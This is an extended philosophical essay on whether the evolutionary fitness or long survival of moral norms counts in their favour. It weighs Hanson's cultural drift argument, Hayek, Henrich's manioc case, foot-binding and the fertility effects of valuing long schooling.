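A better defence would find a function that people have good reason to care about. In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) tries to do this for ethics as a whole. In his account, people worked ethics out for themselves, although most people who ever lived thought their ethical views came from some higher authority. Early humans lived in small bands and cared about one another, but not reliably. Someone would take all the meat or ignore a companion in need, and the band would spend a lot of time quarrelling and making up. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. He thinks people began to agree on rules to remedy them about 50,000 years ago, and that remedying them is still the main function of ethics. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, considers this picture of ethics as a social technology Kitcher's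 most useful idea.

On this view, valuing long schooling is a good norm if it makes people more responsive to each other's needs. Schooling may do this by teaching people about lives unlike their own. But the norm may make people less responsive if parents compete to buy tutoring that poorer families can't afford, or if graduates move away and leave their old relatives alone. A fall from 3 children per woman to 1.5 counts against the norm only if it leaves somebody's needs unmet.

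It is hard to say exactly what the original function was. *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* argues that Kitcher moves between two descriptions of it. Rules might exist to remedy altruism failures in order to avoid the quarrels they cause, or to remedy the failures for their own sake. Kitcher says that a repressive elite that keeps order treats only the symptoms and has left the ethical project. But if the point was to avoid quarrels, repression can achieve that. Suppose a norm of long schooling produces a class of graduates who govern everyone else, and the governed are too frightened to complain. The norm succeeds on the first description and fails on the second. Historical evidence can't easily settle which description is right, since a band that suppressed its quarrels may have survived as well as one that dealt with their causes. Most people would choose the second, but probably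 because they already think that unmet needs matter.

The history is also in dispute. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that morality began well before Kitcher's date and before there were altruism failures to remedy. They also doubt that there has been enough long-term moral progress for him to make ethics objective without deriving an "ought" from an "is". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Ethical Project* suggests that if the claim about original function is wrong, large parts of the book might fail too. Kitcher's view of what ethics is for may still be attractive in that case, but its appeal would come from the value of responding to other people's needs rather than from how ethics began.

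### Moral beliefs as maps of cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser argue in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017) that moral thinking, like some other evolved abilities, works partly because it gets things right. Guessing what other people believe and want, for example, helps a person deal with them because the guesses are often accurate. Similarly, they argue, there are facts about which practices support cooperation and which undermine it, and people with true beliefs about these facts do better together. They claim only a partial success for morality, since much moral thinking doesn't track any such facts. Many other writers, including Ruse, think that evolutionary explanations of moral judgment show it to be false or unjustified.

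In their view, valuing schooling is something like holding a belief that can be checked. The value is broadly right if schooling teaches strangers to trust one another and to work on projects too large for a family. It is mistaken if employers use diplomas only to rank applicants, so that everyone studies longer to keep the same rank. In that case, all the students could be better off if they agreed to stop earlier.

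Fertility matters here when a cooperative arrangement depends on it. Suppose each generation of workers pays for the pensions of the one before. At 3 children per woman, 100 retired people have about 143 successors to support them, and at 1.5 they have about 71. To fund the same pensions, each worker has to contribute twice as much. If the workers refuse, cooperation between the generations breaks down. A society that raised the retirement age or saved in advance could keep the arrangement going at 1.5, and its low birth rate would then not count against its values in this respect.

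An obvious objection is that raiders cooperate too, often very well. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that raiding is still a bad practice because it undermines cooperation with the victims. But evolution selected for cooperation within groups at least as much as between them, so counting cooperation with outsiders needs some support beyond evolutionary history. And someone who could gain by cheating might accept every fact about what helps people cooperate and still ask why he shouldn't cheat.

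### Foot's natural goodness

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot argued that people judge one another by the same form of reasoning they apply to plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is a poor one. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the others but doesn't join the hunt is defective. Human beings can't live well unless they can rely on one another's word, so a person who breaks promises whenever it benefits them has a defect of will. The standard in each case is the life characteristic of the species. Foot meant the part a trait plays in the life of the creatures that have it now, not what selection favoured in the past.

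Foot denied that choosing to have no children is a defect, even though every species reproduces. She accepted that being *unable* to have children is a defect in a human being, but she held that the human good is not the same as the good of a plant or an animal. People can have reason to give up family life for demanding work, for instance. On her view, the regard for schooling may be good, since learning has a large place in human life. It would be at fault if it crowded out other parts of that life, as when people who wanted a family find at 40 that they have left it too late. Two societies with the same 1.5 children per woman could therefore deserve different verdicts, depending on whether people had the families they hoped for.

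Critics doubt that any species has one characteristic life that could serve as the standard. Males of the ruff, a wading bird, come in three forms, and Garson notes that about 1 percent of them mimic females. None is a defective version of the others. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argued in 2006 that humans might vary in a similar way, so some people who lack the virtues would be natural variants, not defective. William FitzPatrick objected that in biological terms organisms are built to spread their genes, often at the expense of living well, so biology can't support Foot's list of virtues.

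The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires the power to reason. It knows that wolves hunt together, but it can now ask why it should take part when it could lie back and share the kill. Facts about what wolves need don't answer that question. Foot would reply that the wolf's idea of reasons is too narrow. In her view, seeing that others depend on one's word is a reason for a human being to keep it, and someone unmoved by this reasons badly. Her defenders similarly reply to the biologists that people learn what a good human life is by living one and reflecting on it, not by counting types or tracing genes. These are good replies, but they mean that we must use ethical reflection to decide what belongs in a good life, including how much room it should have for children.

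## Weigh the argument that only what survives can achieve anything

Hanson's strongest argument for caring about fitness starts from the point that a good life, however people define it, needs someone there to live it. He only has to assume that his readers want something to happen after they die. He doesn't have to show that fitness is good in itself, or that norms have a function they can fail at.

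### The steps of the argument

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson addresses people who don't mind being maladaptive as long as they achieve their other goals. Together with what he says in *On Evolved Values* about shares of the future, his answer to them runs:

1. A person wants some aim, X, to have supporters long after the person's own death.
2. X will have supporters then only if something now leads to them.
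3. Lineages that reproduce less than their rivals become a shrinking part of the future and eventually disappear.
4. So anyone who relies on a lineage to carry X forward has a reason to want that lineage to be adaptive.

This makes fitness an instrumental good, worth having for what it leads to, like money. Someone who hopes people will still be doing physics in 2500 has a reason to care whether the communities that do physics will last, but someone who only wants a comfortable old age has no such reason, except that they need a few younger people to look after them.

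Hanson makes this argument most carefully in *Neo Social Darwinism*, where he tries to separate a defensible claim from a discredited tradition. He argues that to promote X in the distant future, you have to promote something now that either lasts that long or leads to something that does. Because natural selection is our main account of what lasts, he says, it can help you choose what to promote. He concedes that selection is only a means here and doesn't limit the ends anyone might choose.

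He then takes part of this back. For most aims, he says, evolutionary considerations will shape the strategy so heavily that they seem nearly as important as the aim. He adds that because people are bad at telling powerful means from final ends, evolving well will come to seem like an end. He may be right about the psychology, but this confusion is a danger to guard against. Spencer's miser made the same mistake with money. A community that first wanted larger families to keep physics going could end up abandoning physics to have them.

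Separating the means from the end also helps with the worst associations of social Darwinism. Hanson says his approach doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, because they invite retaliation and the victims might have made better allies, but he can't guarantee that it never will. A person whose aims include treating outsiders decently doesn't need that guarantee, because massacring the neighbours would defeat that aim even if it made the group fitter.

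The argument calls for enough fitness to compete, not as much as possible. According to *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive*, people who want to pursue a goal into the future need to be "adaptive enough" relative to their competition. How much is enough depends on the goal. A tradition that holds its numbers steady while its rivals grow will lose its majority, which matters a lot if it aims to govern and much less if it aims to keep a few thousand physicists at work.

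Step 3 also assumes that competition continues. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three things that could stop it: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that a community can ignore its rivals. Even without these, some practices, such as many features of the world religions, last for centuries without seeming to give anyone an advantage. Hanson accepts that people could in principle stop evolution, but thinks a civilisation that did so would risk slowly rotting while it clung to its old values.

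### Two traditions compared

Suppose two traditions, A and B, start with 1,000 members each. Each generation, A produces 10 units of good per member and shrinks by 10 percent, while B produces 4 units per member and grows by 10 percent. The units stand for whatever the person judging the traditions cares about, such as welfare or knowledge.

| Generation | A's members | A's good | B's members | B's good | A's total so far | B's total so far |
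|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 9,000 | 1,100 | 4,400 | 19,000 | 8,400 |
| 5 | 590 | 5,905 | 1,611 | 6,442 | 46,856 | 30,862 |
| 9 | 387 | 3,874 | 2,358 | 9,432 | 65,132 | 63,750 |
| 10 | 349 | 3,487 | 2,594 | 10,375 | 68,619 | 74,125 |

B produces more good than A in every generation from the fifth onwards. Its total overtakes A's after eleven generations, which is more than three centuries if a generation lasts thirty years. After fourteen generations, B's total passes 100,000 units, which A's can never do, however long the tradition lasts.

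A growth rate can't be trusted for that long, but the result doesn't depend much on B's growth. Even if B never grew, its total would overtake A's after 23 generations, because A would have nearly vanished by then. If A's members could hold their numbers steady by giving up 2 of their 10 units, they would produce 8,000 units a generation indefinitely, and a version of B that stopped growing after doubling in size would never catch up with their total. So the example gives A's members a strong reason to stop shrinking but a much weaker one to become like B.

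Holding steady may not be possible, though, if the two traditions compete for the same land. In a historical case Assadi describes, farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Hardly anyone would have chosen this change, and with Stone Age technology nobody could have organised the world's bands to prevent it.

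The calculation also depends on B producing some good. If B produced 0.1 units per member, its total would overtake A's, but only after 49 generations. If it produced nothing good, its total would stay at zero however much it grew, and if its members' lives were miserable, growth would make things worse. A critic who says only that B is fitter has therefore left out how much good B produces per member, which the comparison depends on.

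That number can't come from fitness. If good just meant fitness, B would be ahead from the start, and the figure of 10 units for A would mean nothing. Somebody has to judge how well people live in each tradition, or how much they discover, before we can use the growth rates to judge which is better.

Adding up units like this assumes that more people means more good, which not everyone accepts. Someone might care instead about how well the average life goes. That average falls from 7 units in generation 0 to 4.7 in generation 10, while the two traditions' combined output dips and then almost recovers. But the average falls because A is disappearing, so this person also has a reason to want A to stop shrinking.

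### Whose loss it is

A modern reader might give modern culture the 10 and the Amish the 4. An Amish reader might reverse the figures and would then see no dilemma, because the tradition they considered better would also be the growing one.

The exchange on the forum LessWrong centered on this difference. Hanson urges people to look at their culture from outside. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that, from outside, the culture's replacement by the Amish looks like selection at work, and only insiders would mourn the loss. The post also asks why anyone needs a theory of cultural evolution to make Hanson's complaint, when he could just say that illiberal groups are having more children than liberal ones and that this is bad.

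Hanson replied that people in the Roman Empire who liked its culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it, and that the outside view is meant to show people that such a threat exists. A commenter then objected that this still isn't an outside view, since valuing a culture is part of belonging to it.

The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the conditional argument. A doctor can find a tumour without sharing the patient's wish to live, and the patient still has good reason to act on the diagnosis. The objection does limit who can use the argument, because it changes the claim from "modern values are worse because they are less fit" to "modern values are bad at securing what modern people value". A critic who dislikes modern culture can't use the second claim against it, since that critic may welcome its low fertility.

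Someone outside both cultures can still compare them, as in the example of A and B, and might agree with Hanson about the result. One comment in the thread pointed out that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive. Even people who dislike the culture would have reason to worry if they depend on its medicine and trade.

The evolutionary theory adds a prediction to the complaint about birth rates. Hanson expects that if the Amish or the Haredim took over, they would also become rich and peaceful, form a new world monoculture, and drift again. In October 2026 he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find new ways to drive adaptation. If he is right, taking over wouldn't secure Amish or Haredi values for long either, and these groups would have the same reason to worry as everyone else.

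Another commenter read Hanson as making the stronger claim that without selection a culture loses function and becomes worse at getting *whatever* it values. This would matter even to people with no interest in the distant future. But selection among peasant cultures favoured whatever kept the villages going, and the villagers may have wanted something quite different. So weaker selection needn't leave people worse at getting what they want, particularly where they can test methods for themselves, as they do with technology.

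The Roman case also supports an argument about birth rates less than it first appears to. Hanson says that Christians took over the empire by doubling their numbers as fast as the Amish do now, for three centuries. But many of the new members were converts, and Christian monks later copied the works of pagan poets. Romans who valued Virgil's poetry therefore lost much less of what they cared about than those who valued the old temples, which lost nearly everything.

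### Saving the values that lower fitness

Hanson wants to save what people cherish, which again raises his interviewer's worry, in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, that defying selection is killing modern culture. The interviewer suspects that the reasoning is circular.

The interviewer has found a practical conflict rather than a logical circle, since none of the argument's premises assumes its conclusion. How serious the conflict is depends on whether the values people want to save are the same ones that lower fitness. Hanson most wants to save open inquiry, while the norms he blames for low fertility mostly concern school, work, marriage and raising children. If a society's fertility would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman once employers stopped rewarding the last three years of education, it could shorten its degrees and keep its laboratories. People would then give up something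 they care about less to protect something they care about more.

The conflict is much worse if open inquiry leads young people to question whether they should marry early and have large families. Insular groups may keep most of their children as members partly by limiting what they study. In that case, a society can't combine unrestricted inquiry with Amish fertility, and it has to decide how much of each it wants. In a note added to *On Evolved Values*, Hanson allows that there may be stable arrangements in which maximising reproduction also maximises other things people want, though he expects them to be hard to maintain. The hunter-gatherers had no such arrangement, because taking up farming to save their way of life meant giving it up.

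Remedies can also sacrifice more than they protect. Hanson thinks that splitting the world into many small, insular groups would help restore selection but greatly reduce innovation, which is one of the things he hopes to save. He says that reviving poverty, war and disease might help too, at "obviously severe costs". Someone who values modern culture because it lets so few children die would struggle to justify that remedy. They would have to accept many more deaths now in the hope of preventing others centuries later, based on a forecast that could easily be wrong.

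The interviewer doubts that open inquiry needs saving, because any successor would find it useful enough to want. Many of the interviewer's most open-minded friends come from families that recently belonged to insular groups with high birth rates, and by some counts a tenth of Americans descend from the Puritans of the *Mayflower*. These cases show that the descendants of a strict group needn't stay strict. But the friends grew up near an open society they could join, and Hanson forecasts that this society will be gone.

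A different inconsistency concerns where values come from. In the Overcoming Bias post that compares values to clothes, Hanson suggests that people might replace values they acquired through a broken process. Modern open inquiry spread through much the same schools and elites as late parenthood did. If that origin makes late parenthood suspect, it should make open inquiry suspect too. Hanson could answer that inquiry is worth keeping because it helps people find out which of their other values are mistaken. This is a good defence, but it judges inquiry by its effects rather than its origin, and defenders of long schooling can ask that schooling be judged the same way.

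### Aims that don't need one's own descendants

Hanson himself says that few people care much about what happens after they are gone, except where it affects their children or grandchildren. Over the first three generations, A produces 27,100 units of good and B produces 13,240. Someone who cares about no generation after their grandchildren's should therefore prefer A, even knowing it will dwindle.

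Hanson answers people who care only about the present by asking how we would advise a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and will probably die within months. But the addict is giving up years of their own life, and would probably regret it. A woman who spends her life caring for the sick in her town loses nothing herself if her culture shrinks two centuries later. She might still owe something to people who aren't born yet, but then the case against her way of life depends on that duty, and fitness matters only so far as it helps her fulfil it.

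Other aims do concern the future, but strangers can carry them on. Hanson considers someone who builds a useful bridge or invents something useful, and whose family, habits and community reproduce less as a result. Such acts make later people less likely to do the same, so he asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts now and fewer later.

Achievement is sometimes worth a loss of population, because an invention goes on helping people who would never have created it. Suppose 100 families each produce one lasting invention per generation and shrink in number by a tenth each time. If they worked half as hard at inventing, they would produce 50 inventions a generation and keep up their numbers. The shrinking families would still have produced more inventions in total for the first sixteen generations, or nearly five centuries. After that, the families that kept up their numbers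 would be ahead. Hanson's question is therefore fair, but the answer depends on the numbers and on how soon people need the inventions.

*The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive* also warns that an innovation tied to one goal loses its value when that goal dies out, just as an improvement to rotary engines becomes useless once nobody uses them. One reader replied that growth compounds, so something that makes a society much more productive for only fifty years may leave it richer for centuries than a modest improvement that lasts for ever. Another pointed out that people often discover a widely useful idea while pursuing a narrow goal. Some goals are also unlikely to die out. Whoever lives here in three hundred years will almost certainly want their children to survive infections, so a vaccine researcher has little need for descendants who share her outlook.

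People can recruit others to goals that only a minority share. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson discusses people who try to influence the future without leaving descendants. He thinks long lives, durable objects and long-term contracts have relatively little influence over long periods. Organisations, movements and religions can have more, but he calls them "standard moves in cultural evolution", not alternatives to it.

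This is a reasonable way to use the term, but it weakens the link with fertility. If founding a school of thought counts as adaptive, then the argument from survival gives people a reason to leave successors of some kind, but not specifically to have children. Hanson tries to restore the link by saying that people like you are the most likely to promote your aims. But these people need not be your children. The people most likely to support long schooling in the next generation, for example, are those who have had a lot of it, whoever their parents were.

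Celibate orders have survived for centuries by recruiting from the population around them, so they depend on other people having children. An order of 1,000 members who each stay for thirty years on average needs about 33 recruits a year. If 12,000 young people come of age each year in the surrounding country, one in 360 has to join. If that population fell by three-quarters, the order would need one in 90. If everybody joined, the order would die out with its last member. Celibacy can therefore last as a minority's way of life but not as everyone's, which is a good reason to be more concerned about low fertility in a whole society than in some of its members.

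The same difference of scale weakens the argument as a reason for a single couple to have more children. In a society of 500,000 women, one woman who has two more children than she had planned raises the average by 0.000004 children. If she wants the society's science or liberty to last, she can probably do more by teaching, or by helping to make family life easier for everyone. The argument is much stronger when a society is choosing its policies, or when a person specifically wants their own family line to continue.

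### Competing first and enjoying the results later

So far, pursuing anything besides growth has slowed a tradition's growth. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman argues that this slowdown could be tiny for agents who are patient enough. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Assadi describes the usual fear about such a race, which is that agents who use all their resources to make more of themselves gradually outcompete agents who want resources for anything else.

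Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can spread just as the Locusts do, and start creating happy lives only once they have arrived at the most distant galaxies they can reach. Both would send out self-replicating probes. Each probe must carry an enormous amount of information for navigation and manufacturing, and an instruction to create welfare later might add a billionth to it. Since engines, fuel and shielding weigh far more than the data, he supposes that the extra instruction might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel at the speed of light. Accidents such as meteorite strikes would make a much bigger difference.

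The argument depends partly on how far the probes can travel. Because the universe is expanding, they can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, so the race ends before the slower probes' handicap matters. In an endless universe, the handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take almost everything beyond them. The probes must also keep their original purpose through a huge number of copyings. Shulman thinks they can, since computers can compare duplicate copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things do.

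The Eudaimonians must also be willing to burn resources for speed as wastefully as the Locusts while the race is on. Shulman thinks they would do so early, when a little extra speed could win many more galaxies, and stop as the universe filled up. Hanson agreed in the comments that a civilisation with a large share of the original frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources, if it was patient enough to compete as hard as the others first. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

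Another commenter worried that colonists would have to use all their resources to defend what they had captured. The answer was that stars are very far apart. Attackers might disrupt a plan to use a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, but the colonists could use it up quickly instead.

If these conditions hold, the argument from survival threatens other values much less than it seems to. Being adaptive would be a step toward something else. Faithful copying would preserve the original purpose, contrary to Hanson's forecast that descendants will come to value reproduction for its own sake.

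The same plan would more than triple the good tradition A could produce, if its members could carry it out. Suppose they live as B's members do for ten generations, then return to their old ways and shrink by 10 percent a generation from then on. They would produce about 323,000 units of good in all, compared with the 100,000 they could reach otherwise.

But human cultures have nothing like error-correcting codes. The people who had to switch back would have grown up with B's values, like their parents and grandparents, and might see no reason to. One of Shulman's readers thought it bizarre to dictate values to beings who will live billions of years from now and will know better than we do what they want. Three centuries is much shorter, but A's founders would face a similar question. If their descendants declined to switch back, the plan would have failed by the founders' standards, though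 the descendants might have learned something the founders didn't know.

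## Decide how much a tradition's long survival counts in its favour

Descendants sometimes learn things their founders didn't know, but they can also lose practices whose value nobody ever understood. A critic of long schooling who relies on the fourth bridge premise takes the long survival of early parenthood as a sign that it has this kind of hidden value.

Survival is good evidence for some customs and almost worthless for others, depending on what kept them going.

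### Rules that nobody designed

Friedrich Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) contains the best-known modern version of the argument. Hayek, an economist who opposed socialism, wanted to explain where market economies came from. They depend on moral rules such as respecting private property and keeping contracts with strangers, and he thought nobody had designed these rules. Many people disliked them, because human instincts suit small bands whose members share what they have and pursue common aims. In his account, the rules spread anyway because the groups that happened to adopt them grew in numbers and wealth faster than other groups, whether or not their members understood why.

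Hayek concluded that people should accept some moral rules that their own reason doesn't endorse. If a reformer can't see the point of an old rule, that is very little evidence against it, since most of the people who kept the rule couldn't see its point either.

If rules spread because the groups that held them grew, an old rule has probably helped some group to grow, but it hasn't necessarily made anyone happier. *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013), a blog post on Hayek's theory, collects passages in which he admits this. He saw no reason to think that such selection had much to do with happiness, and he wrote in italics that "Evolution cannot be just". In an earlier lecture he said that people had become civilised very much against their wishes, and had to accept this in order to raise more children. His theory therefore doesn't show that an old tradition improves people's lives.

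### How manioc becomes safe to eat

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in which growth and welfare clearly go together. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces much of the chapter on it.

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil and survives drought. Its bitter varieties contain chemicals that release cyanide when someone eats them. A large dose soon causes vomiting and diarrhoea. Small doses over many years can cause goitre, paralysis of the legs and damage to the nervous system. Yet peoples of the Americas have lived on bitter manioc for thousands of years without showing signs of chronic poisoning. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare it like this:

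1. They scrape the roots and grate them.
2. They wash the gratings to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid.
3. They boil the liquid and drink it.
4. They leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days.
5. They bake what has been standing and eat it as a kind of bread.

Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who tests which steps she really needs. She assumes the purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and she finds that boiling alone does that. Nobody falls ill at first, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops the symptoms of chronic poisoning, and she has no reason to connect them with a change she made so long ago.

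Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning people who follow it can't easily tell what each step does. He thinks it developed because people copied their healthier and more successful neighbours over many generations. When harm appears this slowly, someone who trusts tradition will do better than someone who trusts her own experiments.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin offer a simpler explanation of why the Tukanoans wait the extra two days. Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich relies on, told them that the wait ferments the mixture, so the bread tastes more like sourdough and has a texture people prefer. The early steps are hard work but have obvious benefits, and the final wait takes time but little effort, so cooks who just wanted good bread might have kept every step. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired the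 taste because they already made bread this way, and they suggest testing this by giving samples to people from other cultures.

Other communities have understood the danger. A reader of their post quoted the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing. After a bad harvest, farmers sold all their processed cassava, came home hungry, and ate the roots straight from the fields. Mercier replied that this was a different population, and probably a case of acute poisoning, which is easier to trace to its cause.

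The waiting step removes cyanide whether people wait out of faith or for the flavour, so manioc is still a case of hidden benefit. But if flavour alone could have preserved the step, its survival is weaker evidence of that benefit than Henrich suggests. We know the step protects people because Dufour measured the cyanide.

Henrich also chose manioc as an example because it works. To learn how often old customs have a hidden benefit, researchers would have to choose customs without knowing whether they have one, then look for a pattern that only a benefit would explain. Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman tried something like this with 4,578 traditional recipes. They found that people in hotter countries, where meat spoils faster, used more spices and more of the kinds that kill bacteria. Henrich takes this as a sign that spicy cooking evolved to prevent food poisoning. This explanation is plausible,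 but it failed on better data in 2021, when Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines. They found that temperature did not explain the use of spices once they allowed for other differences between cultures. Spicy food was associated with poverty and poor health in general.

### What Hayek inferred about goodness

Hayek's critics often accused him of the Panglossian fallacy, named after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed he lived in the best of all possible worlds. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, defends him. Hayek denied that the traditions that won out are necessarily good, pointing out that cockroaches have lasted a long time too. He also said that old rules remain open to critical scrutiny. He concluded that someone who understands cultural evolution will give established rules the benefit of the doubt and expect reformers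 to make the case for change.

Whitman adds that selection could produce perfect rules only with unlimited time and an environment that never changed. In practice, it leaves many faults in place. Some traits outlive their use, like the human appendix, and Hayek thought the ethic of the small band was one of these. Others survive because they are passed on with something useful, as a false belief about nature may be passed on with a religion that helps its followers cooperate. Chance also matters, especially when few groups are competing.

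In *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, Denis (2002) restores the sentences around the passages that Whitman quotes. Hayek did say that old rules need scrutiny, but the only reason he gave there was that governments and other powers had so often interfered with cultural evolution. He wanted economists to show *how* spontaneous rules promote survival, not to find out whether they do. Just after mentioning the cockroaches, he warned that abandoning the traditions he defended would condemn much of humanity to poverty and death.

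Whitman is right that Hayek did not judge rules good merely because they had survived, but Denis better explains what Hayek expected people to find when they scrutinised those rules. Hayek's presumption in favour of old rules is also too general. He treats a rule that thousands of free communities tried and kept much like a rule that one ruling class imposed on everyone else.

Denis's deeper objection concerns Hayek's mechanism. Suppose a rule helps the group but harms each person who follows it. Someone who breaks the rule will do better than their neighbours, the neighbours will copy the rule-breaker, and the rule will disappear even though the group needed it. Denis accepts that such a rule can last if something, such as punishment, gives individuals a reason to obey. But in 1992 Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment strong enough to keep people cooperating can also keep them doing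 almost anything else, including things that help nobody. Punishment can therefore make Hayek's mechanism work, but it also explains how harmful rules survive.

### Harmful customs that lasted

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many such customs in *Sick Societies* (1992). He thought his colleagues had been too quick to assume that a long-lived practice must serve some purpose. He called a belief or practice maladaptive if it met any of three conditions:

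1. The population or its culture fails to survive because of it.
2. It makes so many members so dissatisfied that the society is in danger of breaking down.
3. It damages members' physical or mental health so badly that they can't meet their own needs or keep their society going.

One of his cases was the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea. They had a ritual, meant to promote fertility, in which a new bride had sex with many of her husband's kinsmen. The ritual appears to have caused infections that left many women infertile. The Marind-anim kept up their numbers by raiding their neighbours and carrying off children. An observer who knew only that the people and their ritual had lasted might have guessed that the ritual worked.

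Edgerton's three conditions for maladaptation are hard to meet, and even some terrible customs don't meet them. Foot-binding arguably meets none, although it did enormous harm. Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, usually starting when the girls were between five and eight. They folded the toes under and tightened the bandages until the arch broke, which left many women in pain and struggling to walk far. Yet Chinese society survived and was among the most populous and productive in the world.

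In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained the persistence of foot-binding as a convention that enforced itself through marriage. Suppose a family counts a good marriage for its daughter as a gain of 10 and binding her feet as a loss of 4. If every family binds and men's families expect it, each family gets 6, while a family that refuses gets 0 because nobody will marry its daughter. If nobody binds, each family gets 10, and one that binds anyway gets only 6. Both arrangements are stable because no family can gain by changing alone. Foot-binding could therefore continue for centuries even if every parent would have preferred a world without it.

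Mackie's account also explains why the custom collapsed so quickly. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, an unbound daughter could find a husband, and the reason for binding was gone. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to none in 1919. If the custom had met some deep need of Chinese society, it should have been much harder to end.

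Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have since proposed a different cause. From interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women, they concluded that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that it declined when factory-made cloth made this work unprofitable. If they are right, the custom had a benefit that most observers had missed. But the income went to households, while the custom deformed the feet of the daughters who did the work. Finding a hidden benefit is therefore not enough to justify a tradition, because the people who benefit may not be the people it harms.

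Slavery shows this on a larger scale. Mesopotamian laws already regulated it four thousand years ago, and it existed in most later farming civilisations. Few institutions have lasted longer. It lasted because owners profited and had weapons and courts to enforce their claims. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that theories of cultural evolution neglect this sort of power when they treat norms as things people choose to copy. Slave labour may also have made some states richer and stronger in war. If it did, slavery spread in the way Hayek described, because the groups that practised it grew.

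Hayek could reply that slavery rests on force and is the kind of interference he excluded. In a passage Denis quotes from an earlier book, he says that harmful ideals would pose little danger where people are free to live differently, since groups that followed them would decline. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes most of the traditions people want to defend. Few people in the past could choose their religion, marry whom they liked or leave their village without penalty. Norms about marriage and children were among the most heavily enforced.

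Bagg gives a more general warning in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*. A practice that spreads well must have something that helps it spread, but it may benefit only one group, or nobody. Bagg adds that persuading people one at a time seldom ends a harmful practice that they gain from following. Reformers also have to change the conditions that make it advantageous, as the Chinese associations did for marriage. Britain did something similar after banning its own slave trade in 1807, by using its navy and treaties against other countries' traders.

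### Moral rules with no remaining purpose

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that societies also have moral rules that restrict people for no good reason, which they call "surplus moral constraints" (Brownstein and Kelly 2019, *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*). One example is the old belief that masturbation is a serious wrong. Buchanan and Powell count it as moral progress when people stop moralising such things, because it frees people from an invalid norm.

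Their conservative opponents repeat Hayek's argument that nobody knows which norms support which others, so removing one that looks useless might bring down something important. They exaggerate it by comparing morality to a house of cards. Moral traditions that fragile would not have survived wars, migrations and changes of religion. Most people in rich countries no longer regard masturbation as wrong, and nobody can plausibly trace any disaster to this change. A better comparison might be an old building in which only some walls hold up the roof. The owner has no reason to keep every wall, but should find out which ones support the roof before knocking any down.

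Some traditional norms may matter more than Buchanan and Powell allow. Brownstein and Kelly worry that the large institutions under which tolerance and human rights spread, such as nation-states and global markets, have also weakened small communities. They cite a study of about 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that hardly anyone is very happy without strong social relationships. Norms that kept relatives living near one another might have protected those relationships, even if nobody followed them for that reason. This possible benefit is worth investigating. If confirmed, it would be a reason to rebuild close communities, though not necessarily under the old rules, many of which also confined women or excluded outsiders.

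Hostility to outsiders may have been useful. Buchanan and Powell largely accept an account of human evolution in which groups whose members cooperated with one another and distrusted everybody else won more wars. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, points out that this account goes far beyond the bones and tools archaeologists have found. Even if it is true, the winners gained at the losers' expense, and the same attitude is a handicap for a country that depends on trade.

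### Keeping what seems to work

The anthropologist Manvir Singh has proposed that customs also last because people keep the practices they judge useful for reaching their goals and drop those that seem to fail. He uses this idea, which he calls subjective selection, to explain why societies with little contact have arrived at similar healing rituals, lullabies and hero stories. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published commentaries on his theory in July 2026.

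If Singh is right, a custom's survival is evidence that people found it useful. How much that tells us about its real effects depends on how well people could judge those effects. People can easily judge a fishing method, as in Hanson's example, but a mother can't see whether a healing ritual cured her child. Most sick children recover anyway, so even a useless ritual will often seem to work. Manioc falls between these cases, since cooks can judge the taste of the bread but can't detect the last traces of cyanide.

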